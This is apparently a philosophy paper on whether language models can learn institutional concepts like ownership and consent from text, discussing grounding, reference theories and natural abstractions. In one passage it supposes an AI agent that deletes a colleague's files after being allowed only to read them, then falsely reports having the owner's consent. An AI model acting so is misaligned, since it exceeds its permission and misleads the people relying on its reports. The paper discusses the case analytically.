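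Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, sets a criterion that no behaviour could meet. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the commitments and entitlements that speakers attribute to one another. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. Greater capability does not bring a model closer to that position, just as a brilliant law student does not become a judge until somebody appoints her. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also appeals to Brandom, and adds that accountability and commitment require genuine agency.

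### What the theorems prove

Bender and Koller also imagined a model that learns from all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to run one. They argued that it couldn't, because the code does not include the programs' inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that programmers write unit tests, which state in the code what a piece of code should produce. Bender and Koller conceded that these tests could give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examined how much a learner could learn from such statements.

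The learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It must then judge correctly, after finitely many questions, whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. It can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their searches end at the same string.

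If values can change with context, there are sets of possible languages for which no learner can succeed. The proof uses a short program that checks whether a number n is less than M, a fixed number that is unknown to the learner and may be infinite. Similarly, suppose a gift in Ana's town is valid without a written deed if it is worth less than M euros. The learner asks about gifts of 10, 100 and 1,000 euros, and all are valid. These answers fit both a limit of 1,001 euros and no limit at all. However many amounts the learner tries, a limit just above the largest would fit all the answers, so it can never be sure of judging every gift correctly.

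The negative theorem assumes that there is no largest possible limit, so it may not apply to institutional statuses, even though they depend on context. A learner that knows the limit is below a million euros can find it in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The theorem also counts a single mistake as failure, a stricter standard than anyone applies to people. And it requires the learner to think of each amount itself, whereas a real statute would state the limit. Someone who watched gifts change hands all day would face the same difficulty, so the obstacle is the finite number of cases, not the restriction to text. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

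A partly different team, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, later reached a more positive result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). They asked whether entailment can be worked out from the probabilities of sentences. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. In their simplest model, speakers pick at random, with equal probability, from the sentences they believe. They proved that x then entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), meaning that a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x.

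For example, let x be "Ana owns the bicycle". Suppose half the speakers who could say this believe that Ana is an adult who may sell it, and half believe that she is a child whose parents decide. Each speaker has four equally likely options for what to say next. Everyone who has said x believes "Ana owns something", so the probability that it comes next is 1/4, the same as for repeating x, and the equality holds. Only half of them believe "Ana may sell the bicycle", so its probability is 1/8 and the equality fails. A learner that knew these probabilities exactly could work out from them alone that owning a bicycle does not always include the power to sell it.

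Real people don't choose sentences at random, so the paper proves a similar theorem for speakers who try to be informative and brief. The theorem still assumes a perfect model of the language and speakers who gain nothing by saying what their listener already knows. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about ten billion sentences of text for four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would need ten million times as many, and a language model has to generalise from far less than that.

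The assumption about informative speakers turned out to be wrong, but text still carried information about entailment. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Sentences entailed by the previous one were more likely than other sentences, because people repeat and explain themselves. In ordinary text, at least about one sentence in a thousand is entailed by the sentences just before it, whereas speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one in 100,000. So prediction does teach models something about entailment, although these tests did not focus on rights and duties.

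Even perfect knowledge of such relations might not be enough to know what the words are about. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, that share no concepts. He assumes that in each community every word stands for exactly one concept, and that both communities have the same number of concepts, happen to use the same words, and are equally likely to follow any stretch of text with a given word. A model that had learned these probabilities couldn't tell whether a word stood for the human concept or the ant one.

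Nissani argues that such a match is possible because the human pattern exists, and whatever exists is possible. But this doesn't show that completely different concepts could produce the same pattern. Suppose the ants' word "owner" refers to a fungus. Human texts describe owners lending things, suing thieves and leaving property to their heirs. The ants would have to write the same things about the fungus in millions of contracts and lawsuits, and it is hard to imagine a fungus for which they would all be true. If the ants' word refers to whoever may lend, sell and recover a thing, they have the concept of ownership. This reply is especially strong if, as Guala and Hindriks hold, "owner" is shorthand for what everyone is supposed to do. It is weaker for a word like "green", because much of what people know about green is how it looks.

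Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on recovering what a speaker meant from an utterance without its context. They write M for the meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, which the speaker and listener share. H is uncertainty, measured in bits, and I is how much uncertainty one thing removes about another. Then

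H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The uncertainty that remains after hearing the utterance is the part that the context cannot resolve plus the part that it can. The larger this total, the lower the best accuracy any model can reach from the utterance alone, however much it is trained. Suppose "I sentence you to ten years" comes from a judge half the time and from an actor the other half, and the context always shows which. The equation is then 1 = 0 + 1, and someone who sees only those six words can do no better than guess.

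Cheng and Cotterell also tested the limit on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when it is obvious, as in the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" Under the theorem, accuracy in identifying the intended pronoun in these subtitles could be at most about 93%. Simply using the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessing "I" was 85% accurate, and the language models did little better.

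The theorem is sound, but it applies only to an utterance read without its context, including any earlier conversation. A model that reads a whole court transcript has the charge, the verdict and the judge's name, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply to it. Statutes, judgments and newspapers contain much of what Ceresa and Ceresa consider lost, because they describe at length who may do what to whom and what happens when someone exceeds their powers. Other facts may never be written down, because people seldom record customs that everyone around them knows, such as which tree on Mer marked the edge of whose garden.

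### Describing a court and sitting on one

In November 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance that the city council had passed. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes how he entered a 49-word prompt, received a full draft within seconds, and hid its origin from the other councillors. The text became law because the council adopted it, and the same text would have been a rejected proposal if the council had voted against it.

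Someone can represent the authority to sentence people without having it, just as they can represent land ownership without owning land. A historian of an eighteenth-century criminal court can explain which judges could impose which sentences, and can spot a judge who exceeded his powers, though she can't send anyone to prison. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I sentence you to ten years" doesn't sentence anyone, but it may still represent what happens when a judge says those words. Ceresa and Ceresa are right that the words get their force from the speaker's position. But to show that a model cannot represent that position, they would also need to show that text contains too little information about it, and their argument from the training objective does not show this.

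The same distinction limits what follows from Fenoglio's argument. If he is right, a model that writes "I promise" has not undertaken a commitment, however well it predicts what people who make promises owe. He treats whether models understand as a secondary question, and his criterion cannot answer it. Schlangen's point about suffering the consequences is also about who is responsible. But his demand that a speaker respond to correction is relevant to representation, because a model that still called Ana a borrower after being told that Ben had never owned the bicycle would fail to track her status.

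A defender of norm participation could object that the historian is a poor comparison. She has never sat on that court, but she has made promises, owed money and obeyed rules, and she may understand the court only because of this. A model has no such experience. The objection is fair, because the historian's case shows that one can represent a status without holding it, but not that one can do so without ever having taken part in any institution. However, a representation, as defined here, only has to carry information about a status and influence the model's behaviour because it carries that information. If this requires experience of institutions, models without it should misjudge some cases, and researchers can look for those cases. If models judged every case correctly, the objection would have to be about something other than representation, such as what it is like to be bound by a promise.

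Bender and Koller's argument remains strongest for particular things. A model might know everything in this story about Ana, Ben and the blue bicycle and still be unable to tell which bicycle in the rack is Ben's. A bill of sale with a serial number would help, but somebody would still have to read the number on the frame. An AI agent that works with files has an easier task, because it can open or delete a file using only the file's name and location, which are text. However, it may not be able to tell from the name alone whose file it is.

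## The view that text can convey institutional kinds

People often conflate two claims that support the view that a model can learn institutional kinds from text. The first, about content, is that a model trained on text could acquire the concept of ownership, because most of that concept lies in its connections to other concepts. The second, about reference, is that when a model writes "owner", the word refers to owners because the people who wrote the training data used it that way. Either claim could be true without the other. A law student who invents a form of title that no country has ever recognised may have a clear concept that refers to nothing in the world. A four-year-old who overhears the word "plaintiff" can ask where the plaintiff is, and so refer to the plaintiff, with almost no idea what a plaintiff is.

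### Ownership as a position in a network

According to conceptual-role semantics, a concept is largely defined by its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill applied this idea to language models in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that a model's internal states can have meaning because of how they relate to one another, even without direct links to the things people talk about.

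Ownership suits this account well because whether someone is an owner depends on facts about use, exclusion, transfer and theft, not on what they look like.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross went further in his 1957 article "Tû-Tû" and argued that "ownership" refers to nothing. He imagined islanders who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. No such condition exists, but the two beliefs together have the same effect as a rule that whoever eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. Ross thought that "ownership" works in the same way, as a link between certain facts and their legal consequences.

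The link lets lawmakers write fewer rules. Suppose there are ten ways to acquire a bicycle, such as buying or inheriting it, and ten consequences, such as being free to sell it or to recover it from a thief. Without the word "owner", lawmakers would need 100 rules, one for each pairing. With it they need 20, ten to define who is an owner and ten to define what owners may do.

A language model could learn separately that buyers can sell, that heirs can sell and that heirs can sue thieves. Or it could learn that buyers and heirs are both owners, and what owners can do, which takes less capacity and also covers cases that never came up in training. This is a reason to expect a language model to form an internal state for ownership, but it doesn't prove that any particular model has done so.

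A common objection to conceptual-role accounts is that no two people have exactly the same beliefs, so if every relation counted, no two people would share a concept. English and Italian lawyers disagree about whether buying from a thief can make someone an owner, yet both are clearly talking about ownership. Ross's picture suggests that the core of the concept could be the consequences of being an owner, on which the two legal systems largely agree, while the conditions for becoming one vary. A model that had learned the consequences would then have the concept, even if it sometimes named the wrong owner.

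Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that relations between representations cannot be enough for meaning. Any number of networks of representations are internally coherent, so something else has to make one of them about our world. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more symbols. They allow that words such as "and" and "or" may be exceptions, because their meaning seems to consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

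"Owner" appears to fall between "and", which has no referent, and "coconut", which does. If Ross is right, "owner" needs no referent of its own, but the words around it do, since the rule that owners may ride their bicycles is about riding and bicycles. Any difficulty a model has in connecting "bicycle" to bicycles therefore also affects its grasp of "owner", but "owner" adds no further difficulty of the same sort. Nobody has ever seen an owner's title, so a sceptic can't object that the model hasn't seen one.

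### Rules made in language, facts that nobody writes down

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, make the stronger claim that a language model has social concepts if it approximates the corpus of all text. They argue that this corpus is a very good model of the "social totality", their term for the whole system of meanings that a society shares, including values such as fairness and categories such as race and gender. A child learns what fairness is from the connections people make between effort, reward and what someone deserves, and later contributes to its meaning by protesting "That's unfair!" Pock and colleagues don't regard the lack of a body as a handicap, because a body gives each person a particular viewpoint, whereas a society's concepts depend on what its members can share.

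The clearest example that proponents of this view give is gender. They hold that the truth about a person's gender is found in language, and that software that tries to infer it from a photograph relies on the wrong evidence. Consent is partly similar, because Ben's words are usually a better guide than his expression to whether Ana may take his bicycle. Ownership is less similar, because if Ben stole the bicycle, saying that it is his doesn't make it his.

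The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris offers a related reason for optimism in his theory of documentality, which holds that social objects are recorded acts. A debt or a marriage begins with an act involving at least two people, and it lasts because a record of the act survives on paper, in a computer or in somebody's memory. If everyone at a wedding, including the couple, forgot it and no other record existed, there would be no marriage. On this theory, a written contract helps to create the obligation it describes, whereas an encyclopedia entry about an oak only describes the tree. A model trained on statutes, contracts and judgments is therefore trained on parts of the institutions themselves.

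Barry Smith's example of a forgotten owner is a problem for the theory. Nobody remembers that she owns the property, and the man in possession of it has destroyed her documents. If social objects exist only as records, it is hard to see what keeps the property hers. But one can still accept that documents help create many statuses without claiming that every status needs a surviving record.

Even so, training data can include the rules people make in language but lack the facts of a particular case. The statute on sales is public, but Ben's bill of sale is in a drawer. He may have withdrawn his permission in a phone call. If Ana got his permission by threatening him, she has good reason to leave no record of the threat. Models also can't be trained on people's memories, which Ferraris counts as records.

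How much this matters depends on what people ask of the model. People expect a judge to know that a threat invalidates consent and to change her mind when a witness describes one, but not to know about threats that no one has reported. A model could similarly learn the rules of ownership in training and learn who owns a particular bicycle from a bill of sale that a user provides. Without such evidence, it won't know who owns the bicycle, though it may still know what ownership involves.

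Missing rules are a more serious problem. Pock and colleagues concede that cultures with strong oral traditions are lost among the many other voices in the data. Suppose the families of a fishing village know from habit and conversation whose nets go where. A user can't give the model these rules by uploading a deed, because there isn't one, and the model may apply the rules of places where people write more.

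Text also records what people say about an institution, which can differ from how it works. Many people in England believe that couples who live together for long enough have a "common-law marriage", although English law gives them no such status. The training data will contain the myth, in forum posts and casual remarks, as well as corrections from solicitors. Pock and colleagues think a faithful model should capture such contradictions because, in their view, a society's concepts are always in conflict with themselves. They conclude that a model is already aligned with human values "in concept" before developers align it, and that alignment gradually removes the moral systems in it until mainly the developers' own values remain.

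This may be a reasonable account of fairness, which people will continue to disagree about. It is less helpful to a woman whose partner has died without a will and who needs to know whether she was his wife. Pock and colleagues also say that models fail to prioritise contexts, meaning that they don't settle on one of the settings in which a word could be understood. Choosing the right setting is a large part of applying an institutional concept. A model could reproduce every written opinion about marriage and still be unable to tell who is married in Leeds. The argument from content therefore gives good reason to think that text contains most of what a learner would need, but not that a learner will distinguish the actual rules from hearsay about them.

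### Words with a history

The argument from reference starts from the idea that a speaker can refer to someone while knowing very little about them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but the ants have said nothing. Now suppose that Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a one-sentence article, his only source on Giuseppe Peano, and sends it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved this. So Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of someone else.

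Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by externalism, the view that a word's reference depends partly on facts its user may not know. In Saul Kripke's well-known version, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke learned it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. A woman who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she uses the word for the trees that experts call elms.

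If this is right, training data is more than bare form, because its words have a history of use that connects them to things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer. They imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates with other people only through text on a screen. He gradually learns to write messages, including one about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano, although he has encountered only text. However, Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way that he does.

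According to Kripke, whoever picks up a name joins the chain only if she intends to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer talking about the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models can't intend anything and argues that they don't have to. On his reading, the intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Training does the same for a model by adjusting it until it uses words as its training texts do, so the model inherits the reference that the words already had.

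Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words just as their training texts do. People use words to apologise, to give warnings and to describe the red beach ball in front of them, and Koch doesn't credit models with the abilities this takes. Green thinks a simpler argument supports Koch's conclusion. Someone who knows no Swahili can utter a Swahili sentence in a way that respects its grammar, and the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning. Green argues that because models are good at grammar, their words keep their ordinary meanings too, whether or not the models understand them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also holds that a model's outputs can be meaningful, and either true or false, though it denies that the model's names belong to human chains of communication.

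Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, questions whether a word's history can explain what it refers to. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers seems just like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. A history of use can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since XYZ played no part in that history. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen has also been present whenever people have used the word in the presence of H₂O.

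One could add that everyone defers to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag replies that chemists use the word in several ways, depending on the experiment, so something has to determine which use the rest of us defer to. It is hard to see what could do this without relying on the speakers' beliefs, which the appeal to history was meant to make unnecessary. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had suitable intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

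### From "Peano" to "owner"

These arguments mostly concern names and natural kinds. Koch thinks they extend to institutions too, though this isn't obvious. He relies on the philosophers Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, who hold that a word for a social kind such as money can work like "gold". People introduce the word with clear examples, and it then applies to everything of the same type, even if no one can state what makes something belong to that type. The type must be reasonably objective but need not be natural. This would explain how "owner" can apply to Smith's forgotten owner even though nobody calls her one.

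Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that externalism covers only a narrow class of words. They argue that the chain of use behind words such as "democracy" and "love" leads back to concepts in people's minds, not to things in the world. If so, a model's words would have the intended reference only if the model could somehow borrow the concept along with the word.

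Ostertag's problem also has an institutional version. Someone who introduces the word "owner" by pointing at Ben on his bicycle is also pointing at a cyclist, a buyer and a person in possession of a bicycle, and possession has accompanied ownership throughout most of the word's history. But ownership sometimes occurs without possession, whereas water never occurs without oxygen. After a thief rides off on Ben's bicycle, people still call Ben, not the thief, its owner. Such uses do much to distinguish ownership from possession. It would be harder to distinguish the owner from the person a court would recognise as the owner, because speakers rarely have a reason to do so.

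Mandelkern and Linzen add that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave it indeterminate what its words refer to. They point out that this is true of people too, on a smaller scale. It hardly matters for "water", but "marriage" covers different unions in different countries, and a model has learned the word from all of them. Until something in the conversation indicates the country, it may be indeterminate which kind of marriage the model is writing about.

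### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the argument from reference. They argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models have no such intentions, so their output is meaningless.

Their main evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguity. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. Words about property can be ambiguous in the same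 way. "Ben left Ana his bicycle" could mean that he bequeathed it to her or that he walked home so that she could ride. On their view, a model that wrote this sentence without intending either meaning would not have said either of these things.

They argue that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and acquire meaning through conventions that could have been different. Something therefore has to determine which conventions apply on a particular occasion, and ambiguity only makes this easier to see. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English, and they hold that the speaker's intention settles which English she is speaking.

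An externalist can reply that deference takes the place of intention. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't know which sort of bat the speaker means, and later reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". The earlier speaker's intentions, rather than her own, determine what she has reported, so deference has only moved the need for intentions to another person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that people seldom use ambiguous words in this way. Deference is also harder for a model, because Sita defers to one person, whereas a model learned "bat" from millions of writers who meant different things by it, and something would have to select among them.

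Green answers that context can often determine what a word refers to. If the training data use "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for a Greek shipping magnate, a sentence about Aristotle's doctrine of the four causes refers to the philosopher. Sometimes nothing will settle which one is meant, but people can also be ambiguous without noticing. The story of Sita and the window shows at most that intention overrides context when the two conflict. Context might still settle what a word refers to when there is no intention. English courts, for instance, interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable person with the relevant background would have taken the words to mean, not what either party privately had in mind.

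The premise that models have no suitable intentions is also disputable. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a speaker may need only an implicit intention to follow her community's use of a word. Small children seem to have this intention without being able to say what a community or a reference is. It is unclear whether a model could have even this intention.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, models might still represent ownership. Their conclusion is about the sentences that models produce. They accept that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from these sentences. One possible reason is that a model's internal states reliably carry information about the subject. A model's sentence "The bicycle is Ben's" could be strictly meaningless and still depend on an internal state that tracks who owns the bicycle.

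### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's internal states, which are vectors, or lists of numbers, could be about anything outside the text. They call this the vector grounding problem. They point out that researchers use "grounding" to mean at least five things: a connection to the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have established between them, or to facts in a database. They argue that only the connection to the world solves the problem, because the others connect representations to more representations.

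In discussing models that learn from images and sound, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither a camera nor a body for its states to be about the world, and that having them wouldn't be enough. They imagine a brain implant that records everything its wearer perceives and does, and a model that learns to predict the recordings of millions of wearers. The model would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but it would have had contact only with recordings, much as a language model has contact only with text.

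They propose two conditions instead. First, the state must carry information about the thing through a causal connection, which can be long and indirect. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can think about it because others have told them about it, and text gives a model the same kind of link. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. Certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and evolution selected them for it, so a cell that fires when no edge is there misrepresents the scene. Smoke carries information about fire but was not selected for doing so, so smoke without fire does not misrepresent anything.

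Predicting the next token seems to select only for success with text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière look to the later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. This stage favours states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. In a later post about the same work, they suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict the moves of a board game may come to track the position of the pieces, because the position determines which moves are legal. A land registry with strict rules is perhaps enough like a board game for this to work, but most giving and withdrawing of permission is not.

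Their conditions are close to the definition of a representation used here, and they can be hard to meet for consent. Suppose raters compare answers to thousands of questions about whether someone had permission, and in nearly all of them the person who had permission had also heard the word "yes". A state that responded to "yes" would then earn ratings about as high as one that responded to permission, so training would favour the two about equally. If the raters treated a ticked box as consent, training would favour a state that responded to the ticked box. Training could connect a state to consent in particular only through cases where the cue is present without consent, or consent without the cue, such as when a "yes" follows a threat.

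Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly "alien". A state might track a feature of the world that is useful for prediction or reward but matches no human concept. For example, it might respond to valid consent in hospital forms and to mere politeness in emails between colleagues. Such a state could meet both conditions and be about something in the world without being about consent.

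### Referring to consent without recognising it

Suppose an AI agent deletes a colleague's files and reports "I had the owner's consent", when the colleague had agreed only to let it read them. If the externalists are right that a model's words refer to the same things as ours, "owner" refers to the colleague and "consent" refers to consent. The report is then false rather than meaningless, which matters because, as Baggio and Murphy stress, people need to be able to assess whether what machines write is true. But referring correctly to consent did not stop the agent from deleting the files without it.

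Externalism succeeds as a theory of reference because it requires speakers to know very little about what they refer to. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him, and the woman who can't tell an elm from a beech can refer to elms and still cut down the wrong tree. So a developer who knows that a model refers to consent knows almost nothing about whether it can recognise consent. People who misjudge consent are usually still talking about consent. A man who takes silence for agreement is referring to consent when he says that he always has it, which is why others can tell him that he is wrong.

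A developer needs a model that judges his case correctly, so the model must have learned how consent depends on threats, lies, capacity and changes of mind. These connections are part of the content of the concept. If conceptual-role accounts are correct, text could teach them to a model even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the model's words refer to nothing.

Deference can still be useful as a practice. Someone who can't identify elms can ask a forester before cutting one down, and an agent that isn't sure whether Ben agreed can ask Ben. But an agent that equated consent with the words "fine, take it" would have no reason to ask once Ben had said them.

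## The view that different learners converge on the same concepts

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general reason why a machine might end up with human concepts, whether or not it learns from text. His natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. First, distant parts of a system affect each other only through a small amount of information, which fits in a low-dimensional summary such as a few numbers. Second, many kinds of learner will find that summary and use it as a concept.

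Temperature is a good example. The exact positions of the molecules in one corner of a tank of gas hardly help predict what the molecules in the opposite corner will do, because collisions soon scramble the details. Temperature is more useful for that prediction, and a thermometer in either corner will show it. A human engineer and a neural network would therefore both have a reason to use temperature if they had to predict the gas's behavior. If ownership is like this, developers might not have to teach it to an AI system, because any system that predicted people's behavior well would already have the concept.

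Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of them, and argue that several key claims lack theoretical support. In a reply, *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, Wentworth concedes that he was too quick to assume that the summaries are low-dimensional. The concession matters little for the ownership of one bicycle, which a single name can record, but it matters for a country's whole law of property, which nobody could reduce to a few numbers.

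### When one learner's concept is available to another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners that make the same predictions but may explain them differently. Each uses a latent, a variable that it infers instead of observing. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations and L a latent. L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

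Redundancy: H(L | X₁) ≤ ε and H(L | X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that once a learner knows L, seeing X₁ doesn't help it predict X₂. Redundancy means that either set of observations is enough to work out L. For example, the colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant if any small patch of the picture reveals it. As before, H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and ε is a small permitted error.

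Wentworth and Lorell prove that if L is natural, any other latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines L. X₁ and X₂ each reveal L, so L is part of what they have in common, and a latent that accounts for everything they have in common must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to be determined in this way. The other learner might use X₁ itself as its latent, so L is certain to be available only if X₁ reveals it, and the same is true of X₂.

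The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and on average leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so the coin's bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent than the majority is. The majority is not one because 900 heads and 600 heads give the same majority but lead to different predictions about the next batch.

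### The traces of an owner

Knowing that Ben owns the bicycle helps predict who may sell it, who will complain if it vanishes, whom the insurer will pay and what a court will order. These things happen in different places, among people who may never meet, and ownership explains how they are connected. In *Intermediate Concepts in Normative Systems*, Lindahl and Odelstad use algebra to define precisely the kind of link that Ross described. Such a link is close to mediation, because once we know that Ben owns the bicycle, whether he bought or inherited it makes no difference to whether he may sell it.

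Suppose Ana and Ben are equally likely to be the owner, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that each piece of behaviour, such as reporting the bicycle stolen, points to the real owner nine times out of ten, with independent errors. One piece of behaviour then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If X₁ and X₂ were each one piece of behaviour, the theorem would guarantee only that another learner's latent leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the owner, barely less than the original 1 bit. If X₁ and X₂ were each nine pieces of behaviour, each set would leave about 0.005 bits, and the bound would fall to about 0.01 bits. Ownership is a good candidate for a natural latent because it affects so many pieces of behaviour.

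Consent is a weaker candidate for convergence because others often learn of it only when someone disputes it. If Ben tells Ana in private that she may ride his bicycle for ten minutes, and she does, nothing that happens elsewhere is likely to reveal that he consented. A broken leg, by contrast, leaves traces in the way a person walks, in hospital records and in days off work.

Even for ownership, the two conditions hold only approximately. Ben may be able to return the bicycle when its brakes fail if he bought it from a shop, but not if he inherited it, so how he became the owner still matters a little. Redundancy fails badly in Barry Smith's case of the forgotten owner, where everybody treats the man in possession as the owner. A learner could tell the real owner from the accepted one only from cases where the truth comes out, such as when a lost deed turns up and a court returns the house.

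A reviewer of Wentworth's post *Natural Latents: The Math* worries that the conditions suit only universal generalisations. A small part of the data doesn't reveal an average difference between men and women, for example, because nobody could discover it by meeting one of each. Many regularities in social life are like this, including any tendency of owners to look after bicycles better than borrowers do. Legal rules are less of a problem. A rule that the buyer becomes the owner on delivery applies to every ordinary sale in the country, and a single court judgment may reveal it.

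### Goals, rival concepts and agreement

A summary's usefulness depends on what the learner is trying to predict. A program that forecasts bicycle traffic doesn't need information about who owns the bicycles, just as temperature doesn't help someone who cares only about the position of one molecule. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect convergence anyway. A natural latent is the least that a learner has to store to predict one part of the world from another, so learners with limited memory should tend to store it.

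For a language model, the objection is weaker still, because the model is trained to predict what people write, and people often write about theft, sales, inheritance and divorce. The objection could become somewhat stronger when developers then train the model as an agent. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks needs to know which files it can delete, but it doesn't need to know who owns them.

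Charlie Steiner raised a different problem, which is that too many natural abstractions are close to the human one. For example, the concept of a bicycle's legal owner is close to those of the person who paid for it, the person everyone treats as the owner and the person whose name is on the register. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that learners will probably settle on a minimal model of what the candidates share. A commenter objected that learners would then have a different concept from the one people wanted. The objection is a good one for ownership, because the candidates all pick out the same person when a man rides the bicycle he bought last week, but different people when an owner has been forgotten or goods have been stolen.

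Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among thousands of equally good meanings. This argument is persuasive for "bicycle" but less so for institutional words. In *Money on My Mind*, Guala (2025) reports four studies in which people classed shells and cigarettes as money only when these were working as a currency, but many still classed coins and banknotes as money after they had stopped working as one. People seem to use at least two related concepts of money, one based on what a thing does and one based on what somebody made it to be. An AI model could learn either concept and still disagree with many people about what counts as money.

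Possession is harder to rule out as an alternative to ownership. A learner could treat whoever has the bicycle as its owner and then add exceptions for theft, loans and repair shops. If its list of exceptions were complete, it would have a clumsy form of the concept of ownership, because its latent variable would explain all the traces and therefore determine the owner.

But training may provide far less than a complete list. Suppose either Ana or Ben has the bicycle, and whoever has it is the owner in 99 cases out of 100. Knowing who has it leaves an average of only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about who owns it. This is close to the 0.058 bits in the coin example, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a small error. Because their theorem averages over all cases, it can't rule out a learner that confuses owners with possessors, as long as the two rarely differ.

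A latent can also determine who the owner is without the learner having worked it out, just as a large number determines its prime factors even if no one has calculated them. Wentworth's reply takes its title from the complaint that his results don't discuss how learners encode abstractions. That complaint is relevant here because a system that had to work out the owner from a long list of exceptions might not do so before it acted.

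The last difficulty is that a status, unlike a temperature, depends on rules that may hold only in one society. In Guala and Hindriks's imaginary village, whoever last locked up the bicycle may ride it. Someone who grew up there would make bad predictions in a village that favoured the older rider. Within each village, however, the rule is worth learning even if it started arbitrarily, because everyone acts on it, so it can become one of the best predictors of what people will do.

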